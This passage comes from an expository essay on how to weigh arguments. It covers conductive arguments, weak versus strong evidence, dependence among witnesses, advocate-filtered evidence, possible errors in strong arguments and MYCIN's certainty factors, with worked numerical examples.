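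Possin also criticises the philosopher Hans Hansen's attempt to make the weighing explicit by adding a premise that the reasons outweigh the objections. Someone who doubts that the original reasons justify the conclusion can equally doubt that the reasons and the new premise together justify it. Answering that doubt would require a further premise, and so on without end. The added premise could also be true while the conclusion remained unjustified, if the reasons were weak and the objections even weaker. Possin concludes that "the reasons outweigh the objections" is a judgement about an argument and not a part of it.

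Possin admits that he has no formula for choosing between positions either. So even if he is right that conductive arguments are just inductive ones, or parts of a longer discussion, the problem of comparing the two sides remains.

### Equal or not comparable

Someone who weighs by judgement will sometimes find that neither side seems stronger. The two sides may be equal, or they may not be comparable. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell these apart.

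Suppose that arguments A and B seem evenly matched, and let A+ be a slightly stronger version of A. If A and B are equally strong, A+ must be stronger than B. So if A+ is not stronger than B, A and B are not equally strong. If, in addition, neither A nor B is stronger than the other, they are not comparable.

Keynes's walker cannot decide between the high barometer, which suggests dry weather, and the black clouds, which suggest rain. If these reasons were equally strong, a slightly higher barometer should make dry weather seem more likely than rain, so if the walker still cannot decide after such a rise, the reasons were not equal. By contrast, someone who trusts Jones and Smith equally about the rain, and then learns that Jones had a slightly better view of the sky, should lean towards Jones.

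The test is less reliable when people cannot perceive small differences. An improvement of less than about half a deciban, Good's limit for human intuition, could break an exact tie without anyone noticing. A larger improvement only partly helps, because comparing two barometer readings is easier than comparing a barometer with clouds. When an obvious improvement fails to tip the balance, either the arguments are not comparable or the person does not know how they compare. In both cases, treating them as exactly equal would be a mistake.

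This matters for any method that cancels reasons against each other, as Franklin's does. The 2010 paper suggests that people often hold minor considerations in reserve, in case the major ones tie. It adds that a case may be impossible to resolve when there are two strong reasons on each side and one weak reason for the conclusion. If the strong reasons on each side were exactly equal, the weak one would settle the case. If it doesn't, the strong reasons were not equal, and it was a mistake to cancel them.

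### Choosing a weighing function

*Formalizing Balancing Arguments* (Gordon and Walton, 2016) describes a way to put such judgements into a computer program, version 4 of the Carneades argumentation system. The person modelling the problem chooses a suitable weighing function for each type of argument, instead of using one formula for all of them. The function gives an argument a weight from 0 to 1, which can depend on the other arguments in the network and on which statements the program has accepted or rejected so far. The modeller also chooses a standard of proof. Under "preponderance of the evidence", an option wins if some argument for it weighs more than every argument for any other option.

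Gordon and Walton's example is the choice between a Porsche and a Volvo. The premises of each argument describe a car's type, price, safety and speed. The weighing function multiplies each proven property by its importance to the buyer and adds the results. Because it uses proven properties rather than claimed ones, an argument can gain weight when one of its premises fails. If the arguer claims only medium safety for a car that turns out to be very safe, the argument for buying it becomes stronger.

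This example uses invented scores to show how much the choice of function matters. Suppose the Porsche scores 0.5 for safety, 0 for price and 1 for speed, and the Volvo scores 1 for safety, 0.5 for price and 0.5 for speed.

| Importance of safety, price and speed | Porsche | Volvo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The model partly overcomes the objection that nobody can check weighing by judgement. A critic can see how much importance the buyer gives to speed, ask why, and test whether giving it more or less importance would change the decision. The program also applies the same standards to every car, whereas a person might care about safety only when it favours the car they already want.

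But the critic can check only that the result follows from the function, and the function comes from judgement. The model's general rules require only that an argument weigh 0 if an undercutting defeater succeeds against it, so they would permit a function that gave more weight to worse cars. Gordon and Walton acknowledge that some weighing functions may not be sensible and leave further restrictions to future work. A modeller could test a function on past cases if the question has known answers, as researchers test formulas for diagnosis. For a question like the one about the hotel, they could test only whether the function gives results that people accept in other cases.

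Like Pollock's numbers, the weights rule out incomparability. A modeller could imitate incomparability with a standard of proof that requires a lead of, say, 0.1. Two options at 0.50 would then both fail, and would still fail if one rose to 0.55. But the program would rank the improved option higher, while Keynes's walker cannot rank dry weather and rain at all.

In the standing example, the claim loses under preponderance of the evidence if the modeller enters the four weak arguments separately with their scores as weights, because none of them outweighs the 0.8 on the other side. If the modeller makes them four premises of one argument, the result depends on the weighing function. The claim wins if the function adds the scores, up to the maximum of 1, and loses if it uses Bernoulli's rule. Govier would not give a verdict from the scores alone, because the example specifies neither the topic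 nor the context. She thinks the importance of a reason depends on both, so no general method exists.

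## Whether many weak arguments can outweigh one strong argument

Someone who weighs arguments by judgement still has to decide how much attention to give a long list of weak ones. In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people who look for one strong argument often give such lists too little attention. He had made this mistake himself when he tried to settle important questions with a single argument, and his opinions kept changing as new evidence came in. He noticed that some other people's opinions held up better, although a few of their reasons seemed to him too weak to mention. He concluded that they were relying on many weak, independent arguments that supported the same conclusion.

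### Six reasons to study a quantitative subject

Sinick's main example is the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject, such as engineering or economics, raises a student's expected earnings. He gives six arguments for it:

1. Graduates in these subjects earn more.
2. Finance and software, which offer many of the best-paid jobs outside medicine, law and management, require quantitative skills.
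3. These subjects attract intelligent students, so a degree in one is a sign of intelligence to employers.
4. They measure performance more objectively, so students get more practice at testing their beliefs.
5. Conventional wisdom favours the claim.
6. Sinick knows many clever people who enjoy contradicting conventional wisdom, and he has never heard one of them dispute this claim.

Each argument faces a reasonable objection. For example, able students may choose these subjects and would have earned more anyway, and school mathematics may be enough for the jobs. But the objections are mostly different, so all six arguments fail only if many separate objections succeed. If each argument independently had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all six fail would be 1 in 64. Sinick admits that the objections are not fully independent, since one of them, that good grades are harder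 to get in these subjects, counts against two of the arguments. He is about 90 per cent confident in the claim.

His calculation applies Bernoulli's rule, which Fox and colleagues used for the patient who might have cancer, to six arguments that each have a strength of 0.5. The rule treats any argument that survives its objections as proof of the claim, and conventional wisdom certainly doesn't prove it. So 1.5 per cent is not the probability that the claim is false, and the 90 per cent figure is Sinick's judgement. The arguments also overlap. One critic pointed out that well-paid jobs in finance and software are part of the reason quantitative graduates earn more. The last two arguments also overlap, because both assume that somebody would have noticed if the claim were false.

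Sinick still thinks a single argument would do worse here. Merging the six points into one chain of reasoning would mean leaving out those that don't fit, such as conventional wisdom. A new objection might also require rethinking the whole chain, whereas it might remove only one item from a list.

### The case for one strong argument

Sinick's critics gave several reasons to trust a few strong arguments over many weak ones. People can easily think of weak arguments for what they already believe, but wanting a conclusion to be true does little to make an argument for it rigorous. People surrounded by supporters of one side will hear many weak arguments for that side, and can partly correct for this by comparing only the best argument on each side. Arguments with the same conclusion often have a common source, such as a group of four researchers who carried out nearly all the studies, or one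 popular diet book.

A list of pros and cons can also obscure how its items are connected. If a plan needs five things to go right, serious doubt about any one of them is reason to seriously doubt the whole plan, but on the list that doubt may look like one small objection among many.

In a follow-up, Sinick accepted much of this. He had not meant that someone could choose a position, collect weak arguments for it and stop. He recommended listing the weak arguments on both sides, asking opponents for theirs, and then judging which side the whole list favors and how strongly. He thought four to eight arguments were often enough, and few enough to keep track of. He also recommended combining this approach with the search for a strong argument.

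Sinick gave an example of how his method could fail. An investor likes a new company because its sector is growing, colleagues favour the sector, the plan looks good and the founders are impressive. But the sector is in a bubble, which explains all four observations. He suggests checking how each argument could fail. Arguments that would all fail for the same reason provide little evidence even together, while arguments that would each fail for a different reason are probably independent.

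After these concessions, both sides can accept that independent weak arguments sometimes outweigh a strong one and that dependent ones often do not. They disagree mainly about how often arguments in real disputes are independent.

### How dependence changes the total

When the five arguments in the standing example are independent, the final odds of the claim are 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62 per cent. If two of the four weak arguments only repeat the other two, as when two survivors retell what two others told them, the repetitions have a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who has heard the originals. The odds then fall to 2 × 2 × 1/10 = 0.4, and the probability to 29 per cent.

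Most dependence is less complete than this. Suppose that the four weak arguments are reports from four survivors that a ship broke apart. All four arguments share the assumption that the survivors were not repeating a rumour. There is a 20 per cent chance that this assumption is false, in which case every survivor would report a break whatever had happened. Without a rumour, each survivor had a 1/2 chance of reporting a break if the ship broke and a 1/8 chance if it did not. A single report then has its usual ratio of 2:

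- If the ship broke: 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6
- If it did not: 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.3

For four matching reports, the figures are:

- If the ship broke: 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.25
- If it did not: 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/8)⁴ = 0.2002

The ratio is only 1.25, so the four reports together are weaker evidence than any one of them alone. Four survivors who agree are much more likely to have heard a rumour than one survivor is.

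Other shared assumptions do no such harm. Suppose there was no rumour, but only an even chance of enough light to see the ship. With enough light, each survivor had an 80 per cent chance of reporting a break if it happened and a 20 per cent chance if it did not. In the dark they guessed, and each had a 40 per cent chance of reporting a break either way. One report again has a ratio of 2, but four matching reports have a ratio of 16, exactly as if they were independent. Four people who are guessing seldom all report a break, so their agreement is evidence that they could see.

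| How the four weak arguments are related | Their joint ratio | Probability of the claim after the strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 62% |
| Same doubt about the light | 16 | 62% |
| Two repeat the other two | 4 | 29% |
| Three repeat the fourth | 2 | 17% |
| Same possible rumour | 1.25 | 11% |

The effect of a shared assumption therefore depends on whether the arguments would still agree if it were false.

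Police line-ups provide a more realistic case. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) use figures from experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52 per cent of the time, and estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They then suppose that 1 per cent of line-ups are so badly run that each witness has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt starts at even odds, their formula gives a probability of guilt that peaks at about 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52 per cent with thirteen. They compare this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty.

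Their result applies to unanimous witnesses, but only thirteen of the seventeen *Titanic* witnesses testified that the ship broke apart. The other four disagreed, which makes it less likely that a single rumour shaped everyone's testimony.

Dependence can also make weak arguments stronger together. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, considers an eyewitness whose story would clear the defendant but is so unusual that it may be invented. A second eyewitness tells a similar story. If the witnesses are independent, they are unlikely to have invented the same thing.

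A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the unusual event had a 1 per cent chance of happening if the defendant is innocent, and cannot have happened if he is guilty. Each witness is equally likely to be honest or lying, and a liar picks one of a hundred stories at random. One witness's story has a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of innocence, because the event is so improbable. Two matching stories have a ratio of 103, far more than the 4 given by multiplying the separate ratios, so here two weak arguments easily outweigh a strong one.

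### Arguments chosen by an advocate

The arguments may also depend on who collected them. In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, imagines two owners who each have a sealed box and want buyers to believe that it contains a diamond. They bid for the services of a "clever arguer". Yudkowsky says the arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. The conclusion of a curious inquirer who studies the boxes before writing it is evidence about the diamond, because different signs would have led to a different conclusion.

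What the arguer tells a buyer may all be true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considers a coin that is biased to land heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally probable at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each of those heads has a likelihood ratio of 2, yet the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose what to report. For example:

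- If the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 for heads, or 89 per cent.
- If the speaker mentions three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the odds are about 1.4 to 1, or 59 per cent.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against, or 6 per cent.

The listener's evidence is that this speaker made this statement. For an advocate's case, the relevant likelihood ratio is therefore

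P(the advocate presents these arguments | the claim is true) / P(the advocate presents these arguments | the claim is false)

If an advocate was certain to find four weak arguments whether or not the claim was true, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and hearing the four arguments is no evidence for the claim. In the running example, only the strong argument would then count, and the probability of the claim would be 9 per cent.

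An advocate who is certain to succeed is an extreme case. As dkl9 (2023) replies to Yudkowsky in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, even a clever arguer cannot make a convincing case for many false claims. Suppose an advocate can look in 20 places, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of yielding a weak argument if the claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. The advocate is almost certain to find at least four arguments if the claim is true, and has an 89 per cent chance if it is false. Hearing that the advocate has found four therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, compared with 16 for four unselected arguments.

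Advocates can choose which evidence to present, which gives some support to the critics' preference for strong arguments. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 turns up for a false claim at most one time in ten, while evidence with a ratio of 2 can turn up as often as one time in two. An advocate for a false claim will therefore usually have to search longer for the stronger kind. But a big enough search can find that too, so a listener should also ask how someone found a single impressive argument.

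Yudkowsky warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments just because an opponent selected them. Someone who knows a dispute well has probably already heard the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to assume that the opponent is hiding more of them, and the opponent's facts still count. Courts reduce the problem of one-sided selection by hearing two advocates with opposite motives.

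A person working alone can guard against selection by choosing the tests in advance. One suggestion from the debate about Sinick's proposal is to ask what the world would be like if the claim were true, write down four to eight independent predictions, and then check them all. Failed predictions count against the claim, and someone who looked only for supporting arguments might never have noticed them.

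### Using only the strongest argument

Paul Krause, who worked on the counting logic with Fox, accepts that arguments can reinforce each other if the method allows for their dependence. But when nobody knows how the sources are related, he considers it appropriately cautious to measure the support for a claim by its strongest argument alone. In the standing example, this gives the claim a probability of 17 per cent, the same as Pollock's result. However, Krause sets the weaker arguments aside only because the relationship is unknown, so he could change this figure after learning more about the sources.

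To test this advice, suppose the four survivors either reported independently or all repeated a single source, whose report has the usual ratio of 2. The strength of their combined case depends on how probable a single source was before they spoke:

| Chance of a single source | Joint ratio of the four reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16 |
| 2% | 10 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

The four reports outweigh the strong argument only if the chance that they all come from a single source is below about 2 per cent. Even a small chance matters, because four people repeating one source always agree, while independent witnesses often disagree. If the chance is 50 per cent, Krause's rule gives almost the right answer.

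The rule loses information when there is good reason to think the arguments are at least partly independent. If officials questioned the survivors separately, straight after rescuing them from different lifeboats, a ratio of 2 for all four would be much too low. The same is true of Herman's two medical tests if they measure different things. When the arguments fall into recognisable groups, it is better to take the strongest argument from each group and multiply their ratios. For two pairs of survivors who talked only within their pair, this gives 4 instead of 2.

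The rule is not always cautious either, because it assumes that agreement cannot weaken a case. That is false in Pollock's community, where people confirm each other's inventions. If we allow for the possible rumour, the four reports have a joint ratio of 1.25, so using only the strongest one overstates the support for the claim.

### Errors in the strong argument

An argument that looks overwhelming may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. Suppose an assessment puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand given a flawed argument, the overall chance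 is about one in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the possible flaw.

Ord and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that readers should ignore the paper and take risk estimates at face value, the overall chance in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

The possibility of error also limits how much an argument can weigh against a claim. Suppose someone offers a proof that a claim is false. A sound proof could not exist if the claim were true, but the proof has a probability f of containing an error, and a faulty proof would reach the same conclusion whether the claim is true or false. The person would present this conclusion with probability 1 if the claim is false and probability f if it is true. However certain the conclusion looks, the likelihood ratio against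 the claim is 1/f.

If f is 10 per cent, the proof favours the other side by 10 to 1, like the strong argument in the standing example. Four independent weak arguments can narrowly outweigh it, but not if f is 5 per cent, which makes the ratio 20 to 1. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a finding that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results. Not every flaw changes a conclusion, so the limit for a typical article may be higher than 10 to 1.

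A dispute about the age of the Earth shows how a strong argument can fail. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was only tens of millions of years old. Geologists thought that rocks and fossils needed more time to form, but they had no argument as precise as his. Kelvin had wrongly assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

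In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014), Holden Karnofsky recommends limiting the weight of uncertain arguments. Sequence thinking reaches a decision through a single model, making the best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions, but gives uncertain perspectives little influence, however extreme their conclusions.

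Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the good each does per dollar and then reduces the estimates for uncertainty. In his example, this leaves the vaccination charity with a quarter of its original estimate and the space charity with only 1/8,000. The sequence thinker would still choose the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher. A cluster thinker treats that estimate as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour. They choose the vaccination charity because it has a robust estimate, a better organisation and expert support, and because similar charities have a better record.

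Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one bad guess can ruin the result. He mentions an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for paying to have one's body frozen after death. The argument depends on ten propositions, and Hanson gives each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If just one of them should have had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the final figure is at least 50,000 times too high.

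This supports a limit on how far an uncertain argument should change someone's beliefs, but it doesn't fully justify Karnofsky's limit on decisions. Under his limit, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an argument that it is 10 times as promising. But a small chance of an enormous benefit may be worth pursuing even if the argument for it is probably wrong. Part of Karnofsky's reply is practical. He says that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let an extreme one dominate.

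He still values sequence thinking for producing new ideas and exposing assumptions to criticism. He also accepts that an uncertain argument can deserve more weight after people investigate its assumptions or find unrelated support for it. Checking for errors can also add weight to the proof with a 10 per cent chance of error. If a reviewer who would catch four out of five errors finds none, the ratio against the claim rises from 10 to 46, and the probability of the claim falls from 62 to 26 per cent.

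## Whether support and opposition are mirror images

Most rules for weighing arguments treat an argument against a claim as an argument for it with the sign reversed. Franklin struck out a pro and a con that seemed equal, and Good gave opposing evidence a negative weight. MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, kept one total for the evidence in favour of each diagnosis and another for the evidence against it, and combined them only at the end.

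### Belief and disbelief in MYCIN

MYCIN diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended treatment, using several hundred rules supplied by doctors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a retrospective chapter by the MYCIN team, reports that the doctors used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" to describe what a finding showed. Each rule therefore needed a number for how far its premises supported or opposed its conclusion. The team called this number, which ranged from −1 to 1, a certainty factor.

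The team first tried to treat the numbers as probabilities, but the doctors would not accept what this implied. An expert might say that certain findings supported, to degree 0.7, the conclusion that a bacterium was a streptococcus. If 0.7 was a probability, the same findings gave a probability of 0.3 that it was something else. The expert denied that the findings were also, to degree 0.3, evidence against streptococcus. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who designed the scheme, agreed that partial support for a claim is not also partial support for its negation.

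The expert was right, and this is consistent with probability theory. Suppose the findings raised the probability of streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.7. The probability that the bacterium was something else then fell from 0.9 to 0.3. The findings counted against that possibility, and the 0.3 is what remains of the earlier belief in it. People sometimes misread weak support for a diagnosis as opposition to it.

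The first definition of a certainty factor did measure change. Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s, set it out in two parts:

- If the evidence makes H more probable, the certainty factor is (P(H|E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H)), the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes.
- If the evidence makes H less probable, it is (P(H|E) − P(H)) / P(H), which is minus the share of the existing belief that the evidence removes.

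In the example, streptococcus gets 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and "not streptococcus" gets −0.67. The two numbers add up to 0, whereas probabilities would add up to 1.

### One rule against nine

MYCIN combined the supporting rules for a diagnosis by Bernoulli's rule, so two rules with certainty factors x and y gave x + y − xy. It did the same with the opposing rules, then subtracted the combined disbelief from the combined belief.

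The team found that this sometimes led to wrong conclusions. Eight or nine supporting rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 would bring total belief to about 0.999, but one opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 would reduce the net result to 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199. MYCIN ignored any result that did not exceed 0.2, a cut-off its designers had added to save time, so a single rule could eliminate a diagnosis that all the others supported. More supporting rules would not have helped, because total belief cannot exceed 1 and the net result could therefore never exceed 0.2.

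Bill van Melle, a member of the team, replaced the subtraction. If x is total belief and y is total disbelief, the revised formula is

certainty factor = (x − y) / (1 − the smaller of x and y)

The example now gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99. When the sides are closer, the opposing evidence still has a large effect. Totals of 0.55 and 0.5 give 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The new formula also let the program keep one running total for each diagnosis and update it as evidence came in, because the order of the evidence no longer affected the result.

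The old MYCIN formula treated the two sides exactly alike. One supporting rule could cancel nine opposing rules just as easily as the reverse. The problem was that it subtracted one side's total from the other's on a scale where each total levels off at 1. DF-QuAD, a formula for scoring argument networks, combines supporters and attackers the same way, so one strong attacker limits a claim's score however many supporters the claim has.

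Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains why the revised formula works better. A certainty factor can be converted to a likelihood ratio λ as follows:

- If λ is at least 1, the certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ.
- If λ is less than 1, the certainty factor is λ − 1.

With this conversion, the revised formula is exactly the same as multiplying likelihood ratios:

| | Certainty factor | Likelihood ratio |
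|---|---|---|
| The supporting rules together | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| The opposing rule | −0.8 | 1/5 |
| All the rules | 0.995 | 200 |

The opposing rule divides the odds of the diagnosis by five, but the supporting rules had multiplied them by a thousand. In the running example, each weak argument becomes a certainty factor of 0.5 and the strong one becomes −0.9. The four weak arguments combine to 0.94. The old formula gives a net 0.04, which MYCIN would have ignored. The revised formula gives 0.375, which converts back to the earlier ratio of 1.6.

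### What MYCIN's numbers meant

The conversion reinterprets certainty factors and does not match their original definition. Horvitz and Heckerman show that the original definition cannot give independent evidence a fixed certainty factor. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.01 and a test result has a likelihood ratio of 99. The result raises the probability to 0.5, so its certainty factor is about 0.5. A second, independent test result with the same ratio then raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, so its certainty factor is 0.98. The two results are equally strong evidence, but the second has almost twice the certainty factor because it comes later.

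Heckerman's likelihood ratios avoid this, provided the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1986) shows that these ratios are one of infinitely many probabilistic interpretations that fit what the designers wanted from certainty factors.

Adams (1976) had already found, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, that most of the original scheme followed from probability theory, up to the point where it subtracted disbelief from belief. But his derivation needed the findings to be independent both in the whole population and among people with the disease, which is a severe restriction. If one patient in eleven has the disease and one finding has a factor of 0.7, any other supporting finding can have a factor of at most about 0.04, or the probability of the disease given both findings would exceed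 1.

Adams also points out that ranking diagnoses by certainty factor can put the less probable one first. If evidence raises the probability of one diagnosis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75. The designers had noticed that a certainty factor is close to a probability when the diagnosis was initially very improbable. The approximation is poor for a yes-or-no question, because one of the two answers must start with a probability of at least 0.5. Horvitz and Heckerman report that doctors ended up supplying probabilities where the program needed measures of change.

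MYCIN nevertheless performed very well, even before the revision. Adams suggests that its chains of reasoning were too short and its hypotheses too simple for the faults to matter much. Its record is therefore better evidence that the doctors' rules were useful than that the formula was sound. Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the scheme's limits in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended networks based on probability instead.

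### A claim and its negation

MYCIN's designers wanted support for a claim to count as opposition to its negation. Philosophers who compare measures of evidence have examined this requirement along with others that sound similar. Eells and Fitelson (2002) ask three questions about evidence E and a hypothesis H:

- Does E support H as much as the absence of E would undermine it?
- Does E support H as much as H supports E?
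- Does E support H as much as it undermines the negation of H?

They argue that the first two equalities do not hold in general and that these simple questions are enough to eliminate nearly all the competing measures.

The third equality does hold for weight of evidence. Exchanging H and "not H" inverts the likelihood ratio, which changes the sign of its logarithm, so 10 decibans for a claim are always 10 decibans against its negation.

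Some plausible measures lack this property. One divides the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence by its probability before. In the streptococcus example, the findings multiply the probability of streptococcus by 7 but divide the probability of its negation by only 3. The same findings would seem stronger as support than as opposition, just because the hypothesis was worded differently. With likelihood ratios, the findings favour streptococcus by 21 to 1 with either wording. Bozza (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, argues that the likelihood ratio is the best measure of the value of evidence in court, partly because alternatives fail conditions that any such measure should meet.

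The logic of argumentation has a non-numerical version of this symmetry, which Fox and colleagues call complementation. Grounds support a claim if and only if they oppose its negation, and they prove a claim if and only if they rule out its negation. Under this rule, the proof that a tumour cell is not growth-limited is also a conclusive argument against the claim that it is.

Their theorem prover, the program that searched for arguments, did not follow the rule, so it still counted one argument for "growth-limited" after proving the opposite. It labelled arguments only with degrees of support and treated a claim's negation as a separate sentence to prove, so opposing arguments had no effect unless a user totalled both sides. Fox and colleagues call this a defect and recommend totalling both sides to fix it. But someone still has to choose a formula for combining the totals, and MYCIN's designers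 got this step wrong at first.

Complementation also creates a risk of counting an argument twice. If a historian lists a survivor's report as evidence that the *Titanic* broke, and again as evidence against the claim that the ship stayed whole, the list has two entries for one report. Adding both weights would square the likelihood ratio, turning a ratio of 2 into 4.

### Evidence and its absence

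Suppose a sign appears in 50 per cent of cases where a claim is true and 1 per cent of cases where it is false. Seeing the sign has a likelihood ratio of 50, and not seeing it has a ratio of 50/99, or about 0.5. If the claim starts at even odds, the sign raises its probability to 98 per cent, while the absence of the sign lowers it only to 34 per cent.

If the presence of a sign supports a claim, its absence must count against the claim to some extent. Otherwise, someone could expect, before looking for the sign, that their confidence would rise on average. In the example, the sign has only a 25.5 per cent chance of appearing, so its absence lowers confidence by less than its presence raises it, and the two changes balance when weighted by their probabilities.

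The imbalance can also go the other way, as these examples show:

| Sign appears if the claim is true | Sign appears if it is false | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 0 |

Presence and absence have equal and opposite weights only when the sign is as common in true cases as its absence is in false ones, as in the row with 80 and 20 per cent. (They are also equal, trivially, when the sign is equally common in both, because then neither has any weight.)

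The signs in the last two rows both have a ratio of 2 when present, like each weak argument in the standing example. But the absence of one barely counts against the claim, while the absence of the other disproves it. The strength of an argument therefore doesn't determine how much its absence should count. A historian has to estimate that separately, by asking how often such evidence would turn up if the claim were true.

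This is easy to overlook because missing evidence does not look like an argument. If thirteen survivors report that a ship broke, their reports can be listed. How much the other survivors' silence counts depends on how many of them could have seen the break and whether anyone asked them.

Eells and Fitelson's second question is whether support stays equally strong when the evidence and the hypothesis are exchanged. It does not always. For example, learning that a card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is black only raises the probability that it is the seven of spades from 1/52 to 1/26.

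In *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) conclude that exchanging evidence and hypothesis should preserve the strength of opposition but need not preserve the strength of support. They treat evidential support as an extension of deductive logic, where refutation always works in both directions but proof may not. For example, if "the card is red" refutes "the card is a spade", then "the card is a spade" also refutes "the card is red".

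The measure they favour has the same formula as MYCIN's original certainty factor. For evidence against a hypothesis, the formula simplifies to P(H and E)/(P(H) × P(E)) − 1, which gives the same result when H and E are swapped, unlike the likelihood ratio. Suppose H has a probability of 0.5, E has a probability of 0.2, and both are true with a probability of 0.05. The formula gives −0.5 in either direction, but the likelihood ratio is 0.33 for E as evidence about H and 0.44 for H as evidence about E.

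This is a good reason to use their measure when comparing inductive with deductive arguments. The reason matters less for weighing arguments about one claim, because a historian already has the testimony and wants to know what it shows about the ship. The likelihood ratio is more convenient for combining several independent pieces of evidence, since its value does not depend on which piece came first.

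### Attack and support in a network

A formula for scoring networks has the property Potyka calls duality if attackers lower a claim's score in the same way as supporters raise it. Suppose one claim starts at w and another at 1 − w, and the attackers of each have the same scores as the supporters of the other. Under duality, the two final scores add up to 1.

The definition uses two claims because a single claim often has more room to move in one direction. A claim that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2 but can fall by 0.8. Likewise, evidence with a ratio of 2 raises a probability of 90 per cent by about 5 points, while equally weighty evidence with a ratio of 1/2 lowers it by about 8. Support for a claim at 90 per cent should therefore be compared with an attack on one at 10 per cent.

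DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model satisfy duality, but the Euler-based semantics does not. Potyka gives an example with two claims that both start at 0.5, where there is the same room in either direction. One argument attacks the first claim and supports the second:

| Method | Claim under attack | Claim with support |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.30 | 0.70 |
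| Euler-based | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Under the Euler-based semantics, support adds 0.15 but the attack removes only 0.11. The gap grows with more arguments, because no number of attackers can bring such a claim below 0.25. Suppose forty arguments with a score of 0.3 count against "the ship stayed whole". Treating them as attackers of that claim leaves its score at 0.25. Treating them as supporters of "the ship broke" instead raises that claim's score almost to 1, which would suggest a score near 0 for "the ship stayed whole".

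This difference comes from the shape of the formula, not from the forty arguments, and it makes the result depend on which of two opposite statements a user happens to write. That is a reason to avoid the formula for factual questions. If a user wants to require more of attackers than of supporters, it is better to state that requirement openly than to leave it implicit in the formula.

### Undercutting defeaters

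Complementation turns a rebutting defeater, but not an undercutting one, into support for the opposite claim. Heckerman's burglar alarm example shows what happens when a program ignores this difference.

Two neighbours, Dr Watson and Mrs Gibbons, call Mr Holmes to say that his alarm is ringing. Their calls have certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.9 as evidence of the alarm, and these combine to 0.95. The alarm has a factor of 0.99 as evidence of a burglary, so together the calls support a burglary to degree 0.94. Holmes then remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and hears on the radio that there has been one.

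A rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary is an obvious fix, but it gives an absurd result when nobody has phoned. If the rule has a factor of, say, −0.7, the revised formula leaves the calls supporting a burglary to degree 0.80. But even with no calls, the rule would make the earthquake strong evidence that no one had broken in. Heckerman concludes that the effect of a piece of evidence can depend on what else is known. In Pollock's terms, the rule wrongly treats the earthquake as a rebutting defeater, when it undercuts the inference from the alarm to a burglary, and there is no such inference without an alarm.

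Some facts strengthen an inference without directly supporting its conclusion, which makes them the supporting counterpart of undercutting defeaters. For example, learning that a lamp gives ordinary white light strengthens the inference from an object looking red to its being red. But the two kinds of fact seldom have equal effects.

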